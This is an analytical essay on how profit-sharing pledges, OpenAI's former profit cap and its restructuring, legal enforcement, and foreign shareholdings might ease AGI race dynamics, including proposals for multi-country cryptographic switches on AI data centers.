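### How a pledge could make winning more attractive

Larks (2023) argues in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, that a windfall clause could also backfire because somebody has to choose how to spend the money. A large public company usually has many owners, including pension and index funds, and they receive most of its profits. If the company pledges half of its profits to benefit humanity and its chief executive chooses the causes, the clause takes that money from the owners and lets one person direct it.

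Take a founder who owns 10% of Alder and expects a prize of 100. Without a pledge, the founder gets 10. If Alder pledges half, the founder gets 5 and directs another 50 to good causes. Let c be the value to the founder of directing one dollar to charity, compared with having a dollar to keep. The pledge makes winning more attractive if

5 + 50c > 10, so c > 0.10.

The founder only has to value a donated dollar at more than 10 cents. This threshold is the same however much Alder pledges, because it equals the fraction of the company the founder owns. For a hired manager who owns 1%, it is one cent. Many rich people care a great deal about politics or philanthropy, so most of them would probably pass this threshold.

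The clause also makes losing worse for the head of Birch, who probably owns a little of Alder through an index fund or retirement account and would receive less from that stake. Larks thinks this matters, though the sum must be small compared with the prize. Fear of what Alder's chief executive would do with trillions of dollars probably matters much more. An executive who could accept losing to a company owned by millions of investors might fight hard to stop a political enemy from controlling that much money.

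A commenter replied that O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed paying an outside trust that the developer doesn't control. Larks answered that the criticism was about how companies would probably carry out the idea. Larks knew of no company that had set up a binding trust, and expected managers to heavily influence the design of any such trust. When asked whether board oversight would help, Larks said it probably wouldn't help much, because many technology startups have weak boards.

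The argument therefore applies more to loosely written pledges than to the original proposal. To fix the problem, Larks proposes that all the developers name the same beneficiaries in advance. If the money were split equally in cash among everyone on Earth, Alder's founder would get 5 instead of 10 and have no say in how the money was spent, and Birch's founder would have no reason to fear hostile spending. Larks also considers giving the money to investors in all the AGI companies, which would work like a cross-holding, but thinks this would probably break antitrust law.

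The fund that Anthropic created in October 2026 is closer to what Larks feared than to what O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, because Anthropic owns it and has not committed it to fixed beneficiaries. The value of the founders' pledged shares implies that they own about 9% of the company, and the fund holds roughly another 5%. If the founders have a large say in how the fund spends its money, the share of Anthropic's value that they can direct to causes they care about rises by about half, from roughly 9% to 14%. Anthropic's board might limit their influence, but a binding list of beneficiaries would do so more reliably.

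## Whether a promise to share profits would be kept

Even a pledge with fixed beneficiaries slows nobody down if rivals expect the winner to break it. A company gives up little by signing early, but it will be tempted to break the pledge once the windfall arrives. Suppose a company owed the $488 billion a year in the example from O'Keefe and colleagues. If its lawyers had only a one-in-ten chance of getting it out of one year's payment, it could spend $40 billion on them and still expect to save money.

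No company has owed money under a windfall clause, so no such clause has been tested. The closest case is OpenAI's cap on its investors' returns, which lasted from 2019 to 2025.

### How OpenAI capped its investors' returns

OpenAI introduced the cap in March 2019, when the original nonprofit set up a for-profit partnership. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. Everything above that would go to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion, as TechCrunch pointed out at the time. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor separately and expected later investors to accept lower multiples.

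The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake, and only those without a stake could vote on payouts. Investors signed documents that opened with a warning that OpenAI's mission came before their returns. But OpenAI also left itself room to make changes, writing, "We may update our implementation as the world changes."

This arrangement had a weakness that the proposed windfall clause would avoid. The nonprofit that was supposed to receive the excess profits also controlled the company that would owe them. If the nonprofit's directors wanted to raise a cap to please investors, no independent body had a contractual right to refuse.

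The cap soon became hard for outsiders to track. *The Information* and *The Economist* reported in 2023 that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, which adds that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. If the increase applied to the original cap of 100 times, the limit would pass 1,000 times after 13 increases. Musk's lawyers later argued that a $10 billion investment by Microsoft in 2023 had removed the caps altogether. But in May 2025, Altman still described the capped-profit structure as OpenAI's current one.

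### What replaced the cap

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into an ordinary public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would lose control and run charitable programs instead. After months of opposition, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control but that it would remove the profit caps. It completed the restructuring that October.

Investors and employees now hold ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant for an undisclosed number of additional shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Under the old structure, the nonprofit reportedly owned only about 2%, plus the right to all returns above the caps, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain,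 a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee and several nonprofit advocates.

The effect of this exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Take an investor who put in $10 million in 2019 and, after later share sales, has a claim to 0.1% of the company. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps limit total payouts to investors and employees to $2 trillion, since the real total is secret. The table treats the company's whole value as money to pay out and leaves out taxes and any further share sales.

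| OpenAI's value | Structure | First investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Profit cap | $500 million | $10 billion |
| $500 billion | Ordinary shares | $500 million | $130 billion |
| $10 trillion | Profit cap | $1 billion | $8 trillion |
| $10 trillion | Ordinary shares | $10 billion | $2.6 trillion, plus the warrant shares |

In this example, the nonprofit is better off with ordinary shares until OpenAI is worth about $2.7 trillion, roughly three times its value in March 2026. Above that, it would have done better with the cap. So the nonprofit gave up much of its claim to an extreme windfall in return for a larger part of a more ordinary success.

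But the old claim may have been worth less than it seems, because OpenAI could have made the promise ineffective without formally abolishing it. If all the caps had risen by 20% a year for 13 years, they would no longer have limited anyone's returns at a company value of $10 trillion. The first investor would have kept the full $10 billion, and the nonprofit would have received only its 2%, or $200 billion.

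The change would also make the race less safe in Bova and colleagues' model. In the $10 trillion case, the cap would have left private owners with 20% of the prize, while ordinary shares leave them with 74%. With the same lead, enmity and recipients as before, two companies that each gave up 80% of the prize would race in complete safety. If each gave up 26%, the winner's safety level would be 0.51.

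### Why OpenAI gave up the cap

OpenAI's first explanation was that the industry had changed. In a letter quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, Altman wrote that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". With several strong competitors, a single company is less likely to collect the whole windfall, and a company that caps investors' returns may struggle to raise as much as one that doesn't.

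Investors also put pressure on OpenAI. According to reports cited by Obsolete, those in its last two funding rounds could reclaim $26.6 billion if it did not remove the nonprofit's controls by certain deadlines. Before the deal closed, OpenAI said the new structure would let it raise the capital its mission required.

OpenAI's remaining argument for the change was about timing. Bret Taylor, the chair of its board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the Foundation now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but it did not say when it would spend the money. The argument is a serious one, because if AGI is dangerous, money for safety is worth more before it arrives than afterward, and a claim on profits above the caps pays nothing until the company has succeeded.

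Critics reply that the public may have received too little in return. Not For Private Gain would welcome the exchange if the 26% stake and the warrant were worth as much as the old rights, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI has not published the terms of the caps or the warrant. The group also objects that the warrant rewards speed. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model, but the Foundation gets its extra shares only if their value grows by an average of about 17% a year until 2040, so it could lose all of them if the company paused for long.

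The timing of the change fits the worry that developers will drop a promise when it starts to cost them money. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, so anyone who had invested when it was worth less than $5 billion would have been at or near 100 times their money, before adjusting for shares issued since. But OpenAI also needed capital, which explains the decision just as well. The reason may not matter much to a rival deciding whether to trust such a promise. As a race intensifies, developers need more money, and investors can demand more in return.

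### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI could not set all the terms of the change itself, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities that operate or incorporate there. They obtained 20 commitments before agreeing not to object. Delaware's attorney general hired the investment bank Moelis to assess whether the deal was fair to the nonprofit, according to Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service.

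Most of the commitments in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) concern control of OpenAI. Only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in its control over the company. A court in San Francisco would settle any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

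The agreement does less to protect the money. It sets no limit on investors' returns and no minimum stake for the Foundation. The Foundation's board may also give up the special shares that carry its power over the company if it notifies the state first.

How well the rest works depends on the Foundation's directors. When the deal closed, all but one of them also sat on the company's board. The agreement requires a second director who is not on that board within a year. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Other shareholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year.

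OpenAI's 2018 charter includes a commitment not to race: if a careful project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The attorneys general made the new company adopt the charter as its principles. But *Not For Private Gain* points out that the promise is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, so it doesn't legally bind the company.

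The attorneys general had this much influence because OpenAI began as a charity and wanted their agreement before restructuring. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not begin as charities. If one of them abandoned a pledge to share its profits, a state attorney general would have much less power to intervene, unless the pledge had already created a charity with its own rights.

### Why Musk's lawsuit settled so little

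Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. In August 2024 he sued, claiming that its leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning his donations into a business. Michigan Public (2026) reported that he wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company, and make OpenAI and Microsoft return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit.

After a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, and the jury found that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before August 5, 2021 (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). Musk had argued that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's investment in 2023. The jury's verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims.

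The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer planned to appeal. OpenAI's lawyer had argued that the donations came without conditions. If so, Musk would have had nothing to enforce even if he had sued in time.

The case shows how hard it is to enforce a loosely worded mission. OpenAI changed in steps, with a for-profit arm in 2019, a huge investment in 2023 and a full restructuring in 2025. A donor who sued at the first step would have struggled to prove much harm, and one who waited until the harm was obvious risked missing the deadline to sue. A windfall clause would avoid part of this problem, because a written contract would state what the company owed and a missed payment would have a definite date. The distributor, the body that receives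 the money, would still have to watch for earlier moves by the company that made payment less likely.

### What a court could order

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts would treat a signed clause as binding. If the organization distributing the windfall promised something in return, such as publicizing the company's generosity, the clause would be an ordinary contract. Even a one-sided promise could bind the company, because American law favors promises to charities. In a standard legal illustration, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five installments and dies after paying two, and the estate must pay the rest. Some states, including California and New York, also require the charity to have acted because of the promise. Setting up the organization to distribute the windfall should meet that requirement.

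A later board could not cancel the contract without the distributor's consent. Shareholders might ask a court to block the payments, but O'Keefe and colleagues expect a Delaware court to refuse, because blocking them would take away an innocent party's rights. They cite a dispute over the sale of the energy company El Paso, in which the court thought the shareholders' complaint would probably succeed but would not force the buyer into a deal it had never agreed to. Delaware courts have given less protection to buyers that took part in the wrongdoing, as in the fight over the cosmetics company Revlon. This is another reason to choose a distributor that the developer doesn't control.

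A developer may not pay even if its promise to share profits is legally binding. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* (2022), John Bridge, then a law student, examined what would happen in an English court. He worried that a developer would find it cheaper to break the contract and face the consequences, which lawyers call efficient breach.

Suppose a company owes $488 billion and a lawsuit would cost it $5 billion. If the distributor has a 60% chance of winning, refusing to pay costs the company an average of

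0.6 × $488 billion + $5 billion = $298 billion,

which saves it $190 billion. On these numbers, the company should pay willingly only if the distributor is at least 99% certain to win. Interest on the debt, lost customers and angry employees would all make refusal less attractive, but they would have to be worth a lot to outweigh a saving of this size.

Once a windfall has arrived, the distributor should at least be able to prove what the company owes. Bridge thinks the greater danger is a breach shortly before the windfall. English courts value a lost opportunity by how likely it was to happen, but they award nothing for what they consider "remote speculation". Suppose the pledge would be worth $1 trillion today if a windfall were certain, and Alder's engineers privately think there is an 80% chance of one. If Alder breaks the pledge, the distributor loses $800 billion. But a judge who put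 the chance at 1% would award only $10 billion, or nothing if they considered a windfall too speculative.

Judges may find large AI profits more plausible now than in 2022, but the distributor would still have to prove how close one company, Alder, was to a breakthrough. Alder would hold most of the evidence and have a strong incentive to understate its prospects.

The distributor might instead ask for specific performance, a court order requiring the company to do what the contract says. English courts usually refuse this if money would be an adequate substitute, if the promise was purely a gift, or if the order would make the company break a contract with someone who had acted in good faith.

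Bridge suggests several ways to fix the clause. A panel of experts could decide how likely a windfall had been, though the company would push for skeptics on the panel. Both sides could agree in advance that a windfall was not remote speculation, but Bridge thinks a court would probably strike this out as an unfair penalty. The most promising idea is for the company to pledge a special class of shares that nobody can buy on the market. Since money can't easily replace them, a court is more likely to order the company to hand them over. Bridge still concludes that a determined developer with good lawyers could get around the clause.

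### Moving the profits out of reach

A developer might also keep to the wording of the clause while earning its windfall elsewhere, most simply by booking the profits in another company with the same owners. O'Keefe and colleagues propose to prevent this by requiring the parent company to sign and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries together. A pledge by Google DeepMind would therefore mean little without Alphabet's signature, and a pledge by xAI would need SpaceX's.

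If the clause was binding, a company could not legally pay the windfall to shareholders before the distributor could collect it, because companies can pay dividends only from what remains after they account for their debts.

Selling the technology is harder to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a sale would not help the owners, because the sale price would count as profit. Suppose Alder's AI is worth $9 trillion and the clause would take two-thirds of that. The owners would end up with $3 trillion whether they kept the AI or sold it for $9 trillion and paid the distributor, and they would gain nothing by selling for less.

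Bridge answers that the sale price might never reach Alder's accounts. A large shareholder who privately expected a breakthrough could persuade Alder to exchange its most promising division for shares in another company and distribute those shares to Alder's owners. If the division's market value was still low, the deal would not trigger the clause. Alder's owners would later collect the windfall through the other company, which had never signed the clause.

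The distributor could ask the court to reverse the deal. English law allows this when a company sells something for much less than its value in order to cheat the people it owes. But the distributor would have to prove the division's true worth and Alder's purpose, and the court would protect later buyers who had acted in good faith. A ban on selling advanced AI to anyone who had not accepted the same clause would protect the distributor better, if it learned of the sale in time to stop it.

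Bankruptcy could have a similar effect without any bad intent. A developer might run out of money before its technology succeeds. An American bankruptcy court could sell that technology free of most earlier claims, and a later owner could earn the windfall without owing the distributor anything. The distributor would have a claim for the lost pledge, but the court would have to estimate its value while the company was failing and a windfall looked unlikely. A distributor that held shares would probably do no better, since shareholders collect only after creditors.

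### What a firmer promise costs

A developer can make its promise harder to break, but this usually costs more at the start. Suppose Alder is worth $1.5 trillion and wants humanity to receive 10% of any windfall. Suppose also that 10% of Alder's present value comes from the chance of a windfall, and the rest from more ordinary success. A promise of windfall profits then costs its shareholders

10% × 10% × $1.5 trillion = $15 billion.

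If Alder gives away 10% of its shares instead, it costs them $150 billion, because the recipients also share in every ordinary success.

| Form of promise | Who can undo it | Cost to shareholders today |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Alder's managers, at any time | Close to zero if investors expect Alder to drop it |
| Contract with an outside distributor | Alder and the distributor together | Up to $15 billion |
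| Term in Alder's charter | Usually the board and a majority of shareholder votes | Up to $15 billion |
| Shares given irrevocably to an outside body | Nobody at Alder, though new share sales can dilute the stake | $150 billion |

The pledge costs investors $15 billion only if they fully expect Alder to pay. If they see a 50% chance of payment, it costs them $7.5 billion. A promise that leaves the share price unchanged may be a warning sign, because investors either see no windfall coming or don't expect to lose any of it.

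Companies sometimes keep public promises. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of Google, which said before its 2004 stock market listing that it would devote about 1% of its equity and profits to charitable work. It followed through the next year. But the amount was small and Google paid early, so the case is weak evidence of whether a company would keep a promise to give up trillions of dollars decades later.

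A term in the charter can be weaker than a contract. If a company's founders hold most of the votes, they and the board could usually repeal it. Alder could strengthen the term by giving an outside body a special share with a veto over any change to it. OpenAI's Foundation has a similar veto over changes to the company's mission, but not over how the company divides its profits.

O'Keefe and colleagues considered having a public body acquire shares in AI companies right away. They recognized that this would get companies used to sharing and would be harder to resist later, but they preferred the windfall clause, partly because companies were more likely to accept its lower cost. That advantage shrinks as a windfall gets closer. If 80% of Alder's value came from the chance of a windfall, the promise would cost $120 billion and the shares $150 billion. Alder would then save only $30 billion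 by promising instead of giving shares, and the public would still bear the risk that Alder never paid.

Shares don't remove every risk. If OpenAI issued enough new shares to increase the total by a quarter, the Foundation's 26% stake would fall to 20.8%. This wouldn't hurt the Foundation if buyers paid a fair price, but a company could sell shares cheaply to insiders or move its best technology elsewhere. The recipient must also be independent. Anthropic has already put shares into its Public Benefit Fund, but it owns the fund, so the transfer is far easier to undo than a gift to an outside charity.

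An irrevocable gift is easier for a rival to verify than a promise. Birch's leaders can confirm today that Alder's owners have given away the shares, so they don't have to predict how Alder will behave after it wins.

### When the winner can ignore the courts

All these arrangements depend on courts that can make the winning company obey. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall would be one of the most powerful organizations in the world. It might find loopholes that nobody had anticipated, or bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers.

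They suggest letting the distributor sue in countries with reliable courts and wide legal reach, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor part ownership. They would also give it access to any AI that could help the company in court. If Alder's AI could outargue every human lawyer, a distributor without a similar system would have little chance in a complicated case. But Alder would control that access and could cut it off when the dispute began. In a shorter paper on the clause, O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause probably can't deal with deliberate defiance on its own.

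Owning shares wouldn't solve this problem, because shareholders also need courts to enforce their rights to dividends and votes, and a company that could safely ignore a contract could ignore those rights too.

Only money that had already left the company would be beyond the winner's reach. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, could sell a tenth of its original $130 billion stake and have $13 billion to spend or invest elsewhere, whatever OpenAI later became. But it would miss any later gain on those shares, which would be worth $260 billion if OpenAI grew to $10 trillion and kept its promises.

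## Whether foreign shareholders could count on their shares

A foreign shareholder has to trust Alder's government as well as Alder. Even if the company paid every dividend it owed, the government could tax the money away, block the payment or cancel the shares. It would be most tempted to do so just after Alder had won the race.

Suppose again that the prize is 100 and the owners of Alder and Birch each hold 20% of the other company. If everyone expects the winner's government to respect foreign shares, the winner's side gets 80 and the loser's side 20, a gap of 60. If everyone sees only a 50% chance of that, and the winner's side keeps whatever the loser's side forfeits, the winner's side can expect 90 on average and the loser's side 10, a gap of 80. In general, if the prize is V, each side holds a fraction x of the other company, and q is the chance that foreigners keep their shares, the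 expected gap is (1 − 2xq)V. A 20% stake with a 50% chance of being honored therefore narrows the gap only as much as a 10% stake that is certain to be honored.

Foreign shareholders need their shares to be honored when AI becomes decisive, and a country's past record may overstate the chance of that. Governments usually treat foreign investors well because they want more investment. A government whose leading company could soon produce almost everything might not need foreign investment.

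### How a stake could lose its value without a seizure

Bostrom would like the host government to promise not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it, or force foreigners to sell their shares. The government would still have other options. Suppose Alder earns $1 trillion a year after its breakthrough and pays all of it out, and Birch's government owns 20% of the shares.

| What Alder's government does | What Birch's government gets |
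|---|---|
| Leaves the shares alone | $200 billion a year |
| Takes half of Alder's profit in a special tax | $100 billion a year |
| Makes Alder double its shares and give the new ones to the Treasury | $100 billion a year |
| Cancels foreigners' votes | $200 billion a year, but no say |
| Freezes payments to Birch's country | Nothing until the freeze ends |
| Forces foreigners to sell before the breakthrough | One payment at the old price |
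| Bans the sale of Alder's best AI abroad | A dividend, but not the AI |

Together, the special tax and the new shares would leave Birch's government with $50 billion a year, a quarter of what it expected, even though it would still own every share it had bought. Alder's government could defend both measures as ways of sharing the windfall with its own citizens. Sanders's bill would double the number of shares in the same way.

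A forced sale could do the most damage even at a fair price. If Alder is worth $1.5 trillion before the breakthrough and $10 trillion after it, Birch's stake rises from $300 billion to $2 trillion. If a law forced foreigners to sell a month before the breakthrough, Birch could receive the full market price and still miss the $1.7 trillion gain that was supposed to make losing the race bearable.

Governments have used or considered several of these measures. In 2022, Western countries froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia still owned the money but could not spend it. In 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives passed a tax bill that would have raised taxes on investors from countries whose own taxes lawmakers considered unfair. Congress dropped that provision before the bill became law.

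### Bostrom's safeguards

Bostrom suggests several ways to reassure foreign shareholders, ordered roughly from weak to strong. The easiest is a public pledge. The president or congressional leaders could promise, when the company starts and regularly afterward, to respect its property. Nobody else has to agree to the pledge, but it doesn't bind the next president.

The company could also lobby against a takeover. It would need nobody's consent to do so, but lobbying works only if politicians have reason to listen. Bostrom notes that defense contractors protect themselves by hiring former officials and placing factories in important political districts. An AGI company would have fewer jobs to offer relative to its value, and voters might blame it for destroying their own jobs. Its lobbyists would also be working for the company, which might accept a law that hurt only its foreign owners.

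A treaty would commit the United States, not just its current leaders. The president would have to negotiate it, two-thirds of the Senate approve it, and the other country sign it. But American courts follow the "last-in-time" rule, under which a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, and Bostrom points out that the other country then has no remedy in those courts. The United States has broken ratified treaties before. In an 1868 treaty, it guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux Nation, but it took the land in 1876–77 after prospectors found gold there. The Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million in 1980. They have refused the money, now worth around $2 billion with interest, because they want the land.

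Bostrom therefore puts more trust in ordinary property law. The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, and he says foreign states and individuals who own American shares can sue to enforce it. This is an advantage over a treaty, because Congress can't repeal the amendment by passing a law. But most of the measures in the table are taxes, regulations or sanctions, which courts often don't treat as takings.

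Foreign governments may also have weaker rights than Bostrom suggests. In a 2002 case against Libya, the federal appeals court in Washington held that a foreign state is not a "person" protected by the due process clause. That case was about where a state could be sued, not about confiscated shares, and a separately organized wealth fund might have stronger rights. A rival government would still want to know whether the clause protected its shares before it spent $300 billion.

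An investment treaty could let foreign shareholders take disputes to arbitrators outside the country, which domestic law does not. It could also protect only foreign shareholders, which would make losing the race less painful without making winning more attractive. The United States and China began negotiating an investment treaty in 2008 but never concluded one.

Alder could make a seizure less rewarding by placing data centers and copies of its AI abroad. It would need permission from the host countries and, under export rules, from its own government. If 30% of its computing power were abroad and Washington canceled the 20% of shares that foreigners own, the host countries could seize the data centers in return, and the loss might outweigh the gain. But Washington would keep its own copy of the AI and could build more data centers. A host could also seize the data centers on its soil in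 an unrelated dispute, and an AI stored in many countries is easier to steal. Since American rules limit the export of advanced chips to China, the data centers would probably go to friendly countries, and China, the main rival, would have nothing to seize.

### Data centers that need foreign approval

Bostrom's most forceful safeguard would let other countries switch Alder off. Each of M countries would hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to regularly send signed messages to data centers in the United States. The data centers would run only while messages from at least N countries kept arriving.

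For example, nine countries might hold keys, with a rule that any six together can stop the data centers. If six stop sending messages, the data centers still receive three, so they must require at least four to keep running. In general, if M countries hold keys and any k of them together should be able to stop the data centers, the number of messages required is N = M − k + 1.

If Birch's country holds one of the nine keys, it needs five other holders to join it to shut down the data centers. Four close allies of the United States could keep them running whatever the other five did. Requiring messages from all nine to keep the data centers running would reassure the rival most, because it would give Birch's country a veto. But that country could then shut down American AI in any dispute, and Washington would never accept that.

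The scheme needs the consent of the company, the American government and all the countries with keys. It would also have to withstand an American attempt to remove it. The data centers are on American soil, so American engineers could try to disable the lock or copy the AI to machines without one. The key holders could react only if they noticed in time. A lock built deep into the chips would take longer to defeat, and a delay of a few months might discourage a seizure.

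If the lock worked, it could also enforce a pause for safety. Six worried governments could halt Alder without owning any shares. The scheme would then reassure rivals mainly by giving them some control, which money alone doesn't provide.

### What happened to three foreign owners

The case of the Russian oil company Yukos is the largest test of whether shareholders can win against a state. Between 2003 and 2006, the Russian government drove Yukos into bankruptcy by demanding billions of dollars in allegedly unpaid taxes, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025). In 2014, arbitrators in The Hague ruled that this was an unlawful expropriation and awarded the former majority shareholders more than $50 billion. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge on October 17, 2025, according to Meerdink's *Dutch Supreme Court brings Yukos saga to an end* (2025). By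 then, Russia owed over $65 billion with interest.

The shareholders have had more difficulty collecting. After the Dutch ruling, the head of the company that represents them said "real justice requires successful enforcement" and promised to pursue Russian state property worldwide (Associated Press, *Dutch Supreme Court rejects Russia’s final appeal in $50B Yukos case*, 2025). An English judge let them proceed in March 2026 (BCLP, *Latest Development in the USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga*, 2026). Russia appealed, and in October the Court of Appeal made it put up nearly £1 million as security because of a "real risk" that it would refuse to pay if it lost (Law360, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*). That month, a judge in Washington was considering whether to pause the shareholders' American lawsuit (Law360, *Pause Mulled In $50B Yukos, Russia Award Case*).

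Shareholders can beat a powerful state in court and still be trying to collect the money twenty years after they lost their company. Those pursuing Russia have some hope only because it has property in countries whose courts it doesn't control. A country that had just won an AI race might also own a lot of property abroad, but few governments would dare to seize it.

The forced sale of TikTok's American business is a closer parallel to AI, because the app's most valuable part is the algorithm that chooses what people watch. In April 2024, Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the business or see the app banned. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, accepting the government's concern about China's access to Americans' data. A year later, ByteDance handed control to a new company with mostly non-Chinese investors and kept just under 20% of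 it. Vice President JD Vance had valued the business at about $14 billion, far below many analysts' estimates.

ByteDance was paid and still owns a stake, so it was treated much less harshly than Yukos's shareholders. But American courts did not protect it from having to sell. If Congress can force out a Chinese owner over a video app, it could surely do so over AGI.

The American government has left other Chinese investments alone. In 2007 China's sovereign wealth fund paid $3 billion for a non-voting stake of just under 10% in Blackstone, a New York investment company. The stake lost most of its value in the financial crisis, but the government did not interfere with it, and the fund sold its last shares in 2018. This supports Bostrom's view that property law works even between rivals. But Blackstone had no technology that the government feared losing, and the fund sold its shares when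 relations between the two countries were only beginning to worsen.

### Whether powerful owners would defend foreign ones

Bostrom argues that rich and powerful shareholders would resist a seizure. He draws on the practice of multinational companies, which invite prominent local families to invest alongside them in countries with unreliable courts.

The argument is convincing if the government wants to take the whole company, but it could take only the foreigners' shares. Suppose foreigners own 20% of Alder, and Congress cancels their shares without compensation. An American who owned 1% of Alder now owns 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25%. The cancellation leaves that investor better off unless it lowers the value of the whole company by more than 20%. Some investors might still object because they fear being next, or fear retaliation against American property abroad. If the Treasury kept the shares instead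 of canceling them, American shareholders would gain nothing directly, so they would have more reason to side with the foreigners.

Rich owners also can't always resist a seizure. Yukos's main shareholder, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was the richest person in Russia when police arrested him in 2003. Rosneft, a state oil company, ended up with most of Yukos's oil fields, so a different part of the Russian elite benefited from its destruction. The United States has more independent courts and many more shareholders, and a seizure there would meet far stronger opposition. But in an emergency, the power officials gained by taking over the company might matter more to them than the money they lost on their investments.

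Bostrom also argues that if elites in the rival country, such as the leaders and business owners around Birch, held shares in Alder, they might urge their government not to sabotage it or race so hard against it. This might work if the government listened to them. Other governments might treat officials who held shares in the enemy's most important company as a security risk and order them to sell.

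### What the United States and China forbid

CFIUS, a committee of US government departments, reviews foreign purchases of American companies. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains that it could once review only purchases that give control, but a 2018 law added some smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Under its regulations, CFIUS can review a small stake in such a company if the stake comes with a board seat, access to technical secrets or a role in decisions about the technology. Buying ordinary shares on a stock exchange usually brings none of these.

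President Trump reinforced this distinction in a February 2025 memorandum, *America First Investment Policy*. It told officials to restrict China-linked investment in American technology, including AI, but welcomed passive investment from all foreigners. A Chinese fund can therefore buy a small holding in Anthropic more easily than it can get a say in the company. If a Chinese state fund tried to reach the 20% ceiling that Bostrom suggests for each country, the government would almost certainly review the purchase. Even when the government permits a foreign stake in a sensitive company, it may limit the owner's votes and access to information.

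The United States also restricts investment in the other direction. Since January 2, 2025, Americans have had to notify the Treasury of some investments in Chinese AI and chip companies, and others have been illegal. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) says officials received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months. Unlike CFIUS, the program has no case-by-case review, so investors must work out for themselves what the rules allow. The ban on AI investments covers systems for certain uses and those trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

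On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed replacing those thresholds with a ban on investing in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains that the definition is broad enough to include robots, drones and self-driving cars that run on an AI model. The public can comment until December 7, and the law requires a final rule by March 13, 2027.

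Even the stricter rule would not cover many small shareholders. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that it would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. The reason is that the Treasury aims to stop investments likely to convey "both capital and intangible benefits", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). Someone who buys existing shares from another investor gives the company none of the money, advice or contacts that a venture capitalist brings to a startup.

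China has tightened its own rules at the same time. In April 2026, regulators told several private technology companies, including the AI developers Moonshot AI and StepFun, to refuse American money unless the government approved it, according to Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026). ByteDance needs approval before existing shareholders can sell to Americans (Quartz, 2026). Chinese security reviews can also cover shares that foreigners buy on a stock exchange. China has also had stricter rules on investment abroad since July 1, according to Cheng's *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (2026).

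China's order against Meta's purchase of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, prompted much of this attention. Manus's Chinese founders had moved its headquarters to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it would buy the company for more than $2 billion. On April 27, 2026, after the deal had closed, China prohibited the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it. Meta cut its operational and data links with Manus by June (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). In August, Manus was becoming an independent company again, according to *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* (Stanciuc, 2026).

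Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, attributes the order to concern about technology, data and skilled staff leaving China, and to China's wish to protect its position against the United States. The Manus founders and investors stood to gain a lot of money from the sale, but that didn't protect the deal. However, Meta owned the whole company, so the case is a poor guide to how China would treat a foreigner who owned 1% of one.

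| Kind of stake | Chinese buyer, American AI company | American buyer, Chinese AI company |
|---|---|---|
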